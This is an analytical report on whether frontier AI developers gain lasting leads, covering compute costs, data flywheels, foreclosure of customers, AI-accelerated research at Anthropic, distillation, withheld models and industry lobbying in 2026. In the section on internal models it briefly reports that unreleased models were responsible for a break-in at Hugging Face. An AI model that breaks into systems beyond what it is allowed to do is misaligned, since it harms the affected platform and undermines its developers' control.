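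Other entrants did worse. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google did the same with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the three startups had realised that rising training costs would leave room for fewer developers.

Renting has also become less flexible at the largest scale. A small customer can rent a few chips for an afternoon, but a frontier developer has to reserve capacity years ahead or pay more. Anthropic reported using $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, and said it cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A newcomer that cannot sign such long contracts could have a higher *c* as well as a higher *F*/*q*. But Anthropic paid the higher price despite being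 one of the biggest customers in the world, so the extra cost comes partly from underestimating demand and not only from being small.

AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have advantages in data, talent and access to customers that other cloud companies, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, lack. A developer that rents from one of the three may depend on it for more than chips. Grogan argues that the three have also overcharged, because a developer that must spend an investor's money on that investor's cloud can't shop around. Such a deal gives a startup the compute it needs, but the cloud company keeps part of the advantage.

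### Spending in 2026

The sums involved are much larger now than when these companies entered. Epoch AI reports that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, meaning their spending on data centres and other lasting assets, was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is four times the rate when GPT-4 came out. If the trend Epoch AI describes continues, the total would be $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

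Such spending adds to the compute that newcomers can rent, so it doesn't by itself show that rivals are being kept out. That depends on whether supply grows faster than the leaders' demand, which it seems not to have done in 2026. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold, though they warn that the two are hard to compare. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%.

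Epoch AI also illustrates, without forecasting, what would happen if the two largest customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, kept growing faster than the rest. If they had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Long before then, they would be buying so much that their growth would depend on how fast the industry could build. Annual spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching 1% of world output, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep multiplying unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

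Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026, made before it sold shares to the public, shows how far ahead a leading developer now commits itself. It disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), about $69.8 billion was due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. About $447.5 billion was due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some $213.8 billion came from agreements that one side could end or that depended on conditions, such as the supplier finding the money to build. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a second amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

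A newcomer would not need to match that sum. Much of the compute will presumably serve Anthropic's customers over two decades, and a company with a tenth of the customers could operate with far less. In the cost formula, the spending on serving customers falls mostly under *c* × *q*, not *F*. The filing is therefore much weaker evidence of a barrier to entry than it appears from the headline number.

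The contracts could still discourage entry. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, with some exceptions. Using a chip it has already paid for costs little more than leaving it idle, so if demand fell short, Anthropic would have a strong reason to cut prices to use the spare capacity. Newcomers would then face the price war described earlier. Long contracts may also tie up chips that smaller developers would otherwise have rented, at least until suppliers can build more.

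The same contracts make Anthropic vulnerable. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors and too much could leave the company unable to pay. He also said, according to EconoTimes, that Anthropic plans for slow growth, around the lowest tenth of the outcomes it considers possible. A rival that waited and rented only what it needed would avoid this risk but would probably pay more for each chip.

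### Would a downturn let newcomers in?

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and a deeper, longer fall could make entry cheaper for rivals. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) compares the AI boom with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. Telecoms investors lost huge sums when the fibre-optic boom ended, and an AI crash could similarly leave utilities and infrastructure funds with cheap assets for the next phase of growth.

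Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects the opposite unless regulators act first. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, he warns that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. The American railway crash of 1873 began when Jay Cooke's bank failed. Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that the crash wiped out more than a hundred railways and brought on a five-year depression.

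Both outcomes are possible because a crash would change both the price of compute and the supply of money. Suppose compute prices halved. In the earlier example, a newcomer could train its model for $500 million instead of $1 billion and serve each unit for $1 instead of $2. An established developer with long contracts at the old prices would not get the full benefit, so the newcomer could have lower costs. But it would have to raise its $500 million from investors who had just lost a lot of money on AI. If the established developer failed, a company with plenty of cash could buy its models and hire its staff, and the hyperscalers would be likely bidders.

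Chips also lose value much faster than railway track or fibre. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, if a chip sat idle for three years, the same computing power could then be bought new for less than half the chip's original price. Cheap assets from a crash would help newcomers only if they could raise money fairly soon.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also gives reasons to doubt that a bust would spread the benefits. It argues that the conditions that spread them after earlier infrastructure booms are missing, whether the hyperscalers make lasting profits or buy up weaker companies after a crash. It describes open-weight models as a possible exception because they would outlive the companies that made them and anyone could build on them, provided that regulation supports this.

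Up to late November 2026, the largest developers could still raise money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). It already had $131 billion in hand before the sale, according to figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A company with that much cash can survive a bad year and buy others that cannot, which gives some support to Wheeler's warning.

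The danger may be greater for companies in the middle of the supply chain. Radar Digital notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on outside finance to buy chips and build data centres. If lenders withdrew, those suppliers might deliver late or not at all, and customers would have to turn to cloud companies that can pay from their own profits. Even these cloud companies have less to spare than before, since AI investment now takes most of their operating profits.

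### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be several years of accounts that separate each developer's spending on research and training from its spending on serving customers. If research budgets grew as fast as revenue while the number of frontier developers stayed the same, Sutton's theory would explain the market well. If revenue outgrew research budgets and new companies reached the frontier, the fixed cost would be keeping fewer rivals out. Researchers would also need a record of failed entrants, including how much money they raised and why they gave up, because a list of only the successful ones makes entry look easier than it is.

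Prices would show whether being a few months behind matters. An economist could compare what customers pay for the best model with what they pay for one four months older, separately for simple tasks and for long, difficult ones. If customers pay only a small premium for the best model, the cheaper one is a competitor and the leaders' spending does little to protect them. A large premium on difficult tasks would mean that compute still keeps rivals out of the most profitable part of the market, even if many companies compete in the rest.

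The terms of cloud contracts are also largely private. Regulators could find out what customers of different sizes pay for the same chip, how long they wait for it and whether a cloud company's own investments affect who gets chips first. If a well-funded newcomer pays the same price as OpenAI and waits no longer, the barrier is mostly the total cost of compute. But if the newcomer pays more or waits longer because the supplier owns part of a rival, the barrier comes from the supplier's conduct, and cheaper training alone would not remove it.

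## Does access to the strongest models turn into a lasting lead?

Compute helps a developer train a strong model, and the developer then decides who else may use it and on what terms. The developer can learn from the model's users, give its own products better service than it gives customers with competing products, cut those customers off, and use the model in its own research before anyone else has it. Saeri and colleagues' phrase "self-reinforcing advantages from model access" could cover any of these four. All of them can bring in money, but not all help a leader get further ahead.

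### Learning from users

A data flywheel is a loop in which use improves a product and the improvement attracts more use. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function, keeps most of it and rewrites two lines. The company that makes the assistant records the correction, trains the next version on millions like it, and sells a better assistant to more programmers. The loop can slow when additional data improves the assistant less and less, or when customers refuse to let the company train on their data.

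Grogan argues that any lasting data advantage comes from the records that build up in particular deployments. The company that built the application, rather than the developer of the underlying model, may hold those records. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a data flywheel in which the developer's customer does the learning.

The mathematical model has two periods. In the first, a single developer sells access to its AI model. It sets a high or low fee and chooses how open to be, from sharing documentation and tools to offering downloadable weights. An application builder pays the fee and adapts the AI model to its product. As people use the product, the builder's engineers learn the AI model's quirks, which makes the same family of models easier to adapt next time. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable AI model at the low fee.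 Openness helps the builder in the first period but makes switching easier in the second, because the builder can reuse published tools with the rival's AI model.

When both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the builder stays with the first one if

learning strength × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

The developer's best strategy depends on the learning strength. Putting the values that Xu and colleagues use for one of their charts into their formulas gives these results:

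| Learning strength | Developer's strategy | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | First-period use | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Builder switches |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Builder stays |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Builder stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the builder would cost the developer too much, so it charges a high fee and lets the builder leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the developer keeps the fee high but makes its model less open so that switching is harder. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts the fee to encourage heavy use, which makes the builder less likely to leave later. Low prices are therefore weaker evidence of lasting competition than they seem, because a developer may be using them to keep its customers.

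Xu and colleagues also find that a rule requiring full openness can reduce total welfare, because a developer that can no longer keep the builder has no reason to offer the low fee. In this example, welfare falls only when the learning strength is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range that the model allows.

The model leaves out how use improves the developer's next AI model, which is the part of the flywheel that matters most for the structural explanation. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so use only makes a customer harder to lose. They also assume a single builder that doesn't plan ahead and a rival whose fee never changes. The builder is harder to keep as a customer if its experience carries over to other models. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how much carries over by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then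 timing them on new tasks with that model and with a rival's.

### Favouring one's own products

A developer often competes with its own customers. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models to the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and also sells a similar tool, Claude Code. It could give Claude Code faster answers or newer features than it gives Cursor. Some programmers would then switch, and Anthropic would lose fees from Cursor but gain the programmers' subscriptions. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a company that controls an input uses it to weaken rivals in the market for the finished product.

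Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this for inference, the running of a trained model. One developer serves a number of identical rivals and has an app of its own. It gives its own app better service when

*a* × *g* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) > *p* × *r* × *e* / *q*

The left side is the developer's gain from making its own app better than the others. Here *a* is the share of an app's quality that depends on the model service, *g* is the profit margin on the developer's app, *S* is that app's market share and *s* is each rival's share. The right side is the fee income the developer loses when poor service drives rivals away. Here *p* is the fee, *r* is the probability that a rival enters the market, *e* is how strongly that probability responds to service quality, and *q* is the quality that rivals receive.

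A developer is therefore more tempted to discriminate if it has a profitable app, and less tempted if it earns most of its money from fees. Besanson reports that in early 2026 Anthropic got about 80% of its revenue from businesses and other paying users of its models, while OpenAI got about 66% from ChatGPT subscriptions.

Besanson also estimates the size of the temptation, but the estimates are unreliable. The paper gives Google a service gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest of any company it compares. In the paper's model, the gap equals the difference between the two sides of the formula. With the values given for Google (*a* = 0.8, *g* = 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side cannot exceed 0.084 whatever the market shares, and the right side is at least 0.0375, so the gap would be less than 0.05. The ranking of companies depends on these values, but the directions of the effects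 do not.

The temptation can also grow over time. In a two-period version, the developer treats everyone equally while rivals build on its model. Once leaving would be expensive for them, the developer lowers their service as far as it can without driving them away. Besanson calls this "open early, closed late".

The model's main limitation is that it includes only one developer. With several, a badly treated customer can leave, and software that sends requests to many AI models makes leaving easier. Microsoft's behaviour suggests that this matters. It owns Windows and Office and has a large stake in OpenAI, yet in March 2026 it offered Claude as an option in more of its Copilot assistant. Besanson attributes this to competition and regulatory scrutiny.

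There is little evidence of actual discrimination. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. Shortly before the successor to Claude Opus 4.6 came out, developers complained that Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved compute to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. From outside, a chip shortage would look much like deliberate discrimination, so Besanson proposes sending identical requests through an AI developer's own app and its paid service over several months.

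### Cutting customers off

An AI developer can cut off a rival's access openly instead of subtly lowering the quality of its service. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also pointed to a shortage of compute. Windsurf regained access after a different company, Cognition, bought it.

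Two months later Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for safety tests and comparisons.

Windsurf's product depended on other companies' models, so it could lose users within days of losing access to one of the best. OpenAI had its own frontier models and kept competing. Refusing access can therefore badly hurt application builders, but it does much less harm to the frontier developers who could end a company's lead.

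### How a research lead could grow

Developers usually finish training a model some time before they sell it. In that time, their own researchers can use it to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If this helps them build the next model sooner, and that model is even more useful for research, their lead could keep growing.

A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose rivals make one month of progress each month through their own research. The leader's models make its research *m* times as fast, and rivals recover *k* months of progress per month by copying. Each month, the lead changes by

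*m* − 1 − *k*

The numbers below are illustrative and start from a lead of four months.

| *m* | *k* | Monthly change in the lead | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | +0.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 months |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 months | 1.6 months |

A leader can therefore work 30% faster than everyone else for years without getting further ahead, if copying is good enough.

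Copying probably becomes easier as the lead grows, because there is more to copy. Suppose rivals recover 7.5% of the lead each month. With *m* = 1.3, the lead settles at four months, where *k* equals *m* − 1, or 0.3. If *m* rises to 2, the lead grows towards about 13 months and then stops. It keeps growing only if *m* keeps rising, which would happen if each better model sped up research by more than the last. Showing that AI helps its developers is therefore not enough to show that their lead reinforces itself.

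### How much AI speeds up research

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions.

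METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On its central figures, AI assistance alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72).

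Tadepalli (2026) gives AI a smaller role, concluding in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. He points out that faster researchers need more compute to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had good reason to buy it. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46%. If both double, progress doubles. If he is right, a company with an excellent research model and few chips would gain much less from the model than Anthropic did.

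The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic had a similar jump in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which makes this explanation more plausible. METR itself thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025 than a year later.

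Staff surveys and code counts give higher numbers, but they are weaker evidence. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in its own research, and warns against taking either at face value. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled a researcher's productivity, because Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. His estimate depends on how much the extra code is worth. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

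Many evaluations have found that agents doing research alone make progress when success is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies to argue that this success does not yet carry over to research without clear tests. METR likewise thinks it plausible that agents can solve textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that frontier developers use.

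These weaknesses are compatible with METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, because an assistant that can't do open-ended research alone can still save a researcher weeks of coding. The weaknesses matter more for whether *m* will keep rising, because once AI has sped up the coding, people's ideas and judgement could become the slow part. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so this limit may not apply soon.

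OpenAI's data on pretraining loss look more dramatic. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the losses OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean *m* is seven. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the change in speed has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, much of the sudden fall was a delayed result of human work. OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of new training methods, with AI contributing, as early as 2027.

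Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3's capability score was higher, at 149 versus 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) mentions the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

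Most of these figures compare a company with its own past, whereas *m* compares it with its rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI both work 1.7 times as fast as they used to, neither gains on the other. If a smaller developer works 1.4 times as fast with the models it can buy or download, *m* between it and Anthropic is about 1.2. AI-assisted research could therefore help a few frontier developers pull away from everyone else without giving any of them a lasting lead within that group.

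Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's results as a sign that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this as a doubling of its previous fastest pace that it can plausibly attribute to AI, and told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. So far there is evidence of only one doubling, and its causes are disputed, so it is too early to tell whether the acceleration compounds.

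### How fast rivals catch up

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lag by four months, or eight points on its capability index, which gives some idea of *k*. A steady gap means that *m* − 1 and *k* roughly cancel out, but both could be large or both close to zero. The slight widening since October 2025 suggests that the leaders' advantage was growing a little faster than others could copy it.

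The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources don't say how large that gap is, but if an internal model were three months ahead of the best public model, an open-weight developer four months behind the public model would be seven months behind the internal one.

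Developers who are behind catch up partly through independent research and partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs far less than discovering how to get such answers independently. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. It passes on only what the stronger model's answers contain, and it doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't query.

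American developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, but it is unclear how much of the catching up is due to distillation. If most of it is, *k* could fall sharply once American developers learned to block distillation or sold fewer of their best models. If independent research matters more, blocking distillation would slow rivals but not stop them.

Methods also spread through what companies disclose. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report covered "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that publishing the company's loss data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Both companies evidently believe rivals can learn a good deal from what they reveal.

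Some American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. This makes a lead less valuable, but it isn't evidence about *k*, since customers can accept an older model without its developer catching up. Open-weight models also give application builders such as Cursor's maker an alternative if a frontier developer treats them badly, which makes foreclosure less profitable.

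That alternative depends on developers continuing to publish strong models. Xu and colleagues note that Meta, which had given away its Llama models through 2025, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Alibaba released its Qwen models with downloadable weights, and people had published more than 150,000 adapted versions by August.

### When safety and advantage point the same way

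A developer that withholds a dangerous model keeps it from criminals, but also from competitors, who can then neither use it in their research nor distil it. To illustrate, suppose that after a general release *m* is 1.1, because rivals' researchers use the model too, and *k* is 0.2. The lead then shrinks by 0.1 months each month. If withholding the model makes *m* 1.3 and *k* 0.1, the lead instead grows by 0.2 months each month, a difference of 3.6 months over a year. Withholding shifts both *m* and *k* in the leader's favour, whatever the developer's motive.

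Anthropic's Project Glasswing was the clearest example of a restricted release in 2026. In April Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers but gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about twelve partners. Mythos was far better at cybersecurity, so a general release could have helped attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so more than 99.9% of paying customers must have lacked access to Mythos, a higher share than the 95% Besanson estimates.

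The choice of partners makes a purely commercial motive less likely, because they included Microsoft and Google, and Google competes directly with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic also published its reasons and promised a broad release once it had adequate safeguards. Still, Anthropic decided which companies could secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors lacked.

Besanson treats this kind of restriction as a separate form of foreclosure, because the advantage lasts as long as the developer withholds the better model, and competition among the weaker models on sale does not reduce it. Besanson adds that restriction can benefit society when the withheld ability is dangerous. Other restrictions in early 2026 were milder. Google limited Deep Think to paid tiers, and OpenAI gave selected users early access to research previews.

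A company could go further and keep a model entirely internal. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Outsiders might then get products built on the models but not the models themselves. In an early example of the effect, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while mathematicians elsewhere had to work with weaker tools.

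Internal use reduces misuse by outsiders, but it does little to prevent accidents. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

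Withholding a model also costs the developer revenue, which both companies need to pay for compute. This gives them a reason to release their models, which partly offsets the research advantage of withholding them. That reason is weaker if products built on an internal model earn nearly as much as selling access to it.

### What disclosure would settle

Outsiders would learn a lot from knowing when a developer's own researchers began using each model and when customers could. If the gap between those dates stayed at a few weeks, private access could hardly explain a lasting lead. If it grew to six months or more, the public comparison of open and closed models would badly understate how far ahead the leading developers were.

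Developers could also measure what private access adds by giving similar research tasks to two groups of their own staff, one with the internal model and the other with the best model on sale. Comparing a single company's productivity before and after AI can't isolate this, because rivals have AI too. METR warns that accurate experiments on researchers' productivity are very hard to run, so a small difference between the groups would prove little, though a difference of twofold or more would be hard to dismiss. Figures for research compute over the same period would help decide between METR's and Tadepalli's explanations of Anthropic's acceleration.

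Companies' current disclosures can mislead even when they are roughly accurate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agree that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but think those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

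Full disclosure of training methods would raise *k*, which is presumably why companies resist it. Disclosing dates of internal use, total research compute and an overall estimate of the speed-up would reveal much less about how to build a model. External evaluators working inside the companies could check the more sensitive details.

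## Does commercial power become political power, and the reverse?

A developer that leads in research can earn more money and spend some of it on political influence. This becomes self-reinforcing only if policy also brings money back to the same company. Either half can happen alone. A company may spend heavily on politics and get nothing, and a government may favour a company for its own reasons, such as military strength.

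### Influence and capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how regulatory capture could arise in American policy on general-purpose AI, a danger that earlier writers had often mentioned only in passing. It defines capture as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. This excludes bad laws that no company wanted and good laws that companies lobbied for. Some industry influence is useful because officials need to learn how AI works from the people who build it.

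Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from Congress, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Control of the information that officials receive came up in nine, and the high status of technology leaders and influence over the media came up in seven each.

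Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. The main fear was that the industry would get weak rules or none. An older theory of capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler, holds that established companies want strict rules because newcomers can't afford to comply. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns of this in AI and adds that sincere safety campaigners may help such companies by drawing lawmakers' attention to possible harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether this is the main danger. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out newcomers in recent decades, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens would also try to sway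 a regulator.

The interviews show which channels the experts noticed, but not how much any channel changed policy. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which policies harm the public. They spoke before the industry began its heavy campaign spending, and donations were not among the six channels they mentioned most.

### From money to policy

Much of the industry's political work since 2025 has aimed to get the federal government to limit state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from hundreds of proposed state bills. The House then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the industry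 got much less than it wanted. Even the order may owe little to lobbying, since the administration already disliked regulation.

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* repeats the Financial Times' figures for the first half of 2026, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's spending for the third quarter.

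| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million |
| Microsoft | January–June | about $5 million |
| Google | January–June | about $6.5 million |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |

OpenAI's lobbying spending had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled, while Google's and Microsoft's had barely changed. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts 11 technology companies and their trade associations, which spent $20 million in the first quarter.

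The companies spend a tiny share of their revenue on lobbying. Anthropic's lobbying spending for half a year was about 0.03% of its second-quarter revenue. A company a hundredth of its size could afford the same lobbyists, so higher revenue does not automatically give a developer more influence than its rivals. Officials may still listen more closely to a company with a famous product and plans for a data centre in their state.

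Campaign spending is much larger. Most of it goes through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to two opposing networks of super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

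Fortune (2025) reported that the larger network, Leading the Future, launched with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), this includes blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. Its reported fundraising totals differ because they cover different groups. In April, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the amount raised by Leading the Future at more than $75 million.

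The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it $20 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's donation contradicts this. The donation also means a win for Public First is not simply a defeat for the industry. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to cope with them better than smaller rivals.

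The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent critic without gaining an ally. Other state legislators may still have taken his defeat as a warning.

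Companies can also influence policy by supplying expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that policymakers who know they lack technical knowledge turn to companies that have it but also have their own interests. Academic advice is not always independent either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent proposal for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy held commercial positions in the industry, which the proposal did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta. Their advice may have been good, but readers couldn't take those interests into account.

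Governments could hire their own experts, but companies pay more. Von Knebel notes that companies can temporarily transfer staff to government to provide this expertise, though people who expect to return to a company may treat it leniently. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's adviser on AI, and Fortune reported that Leading the Future would align itself with his views on regulation. That June, the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. The Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract the same month, which shows a close relationship but not that the appointment influenced the award.

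A company can also threaten to invest elsewhere. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October California's attorney general let the restructuring go ahead, with conditions on safety and charitable assets. He also announced that OpenAI had promised to stay. The attorney general evidently valued that promise, but the conditions suggest that the state had bargaining power too.

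### What the midterms tested

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that industry groups had failed and pro-safety groups had won major victories. By Hashim's count, Leading the Future entered only one competitive race in the general election, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost.

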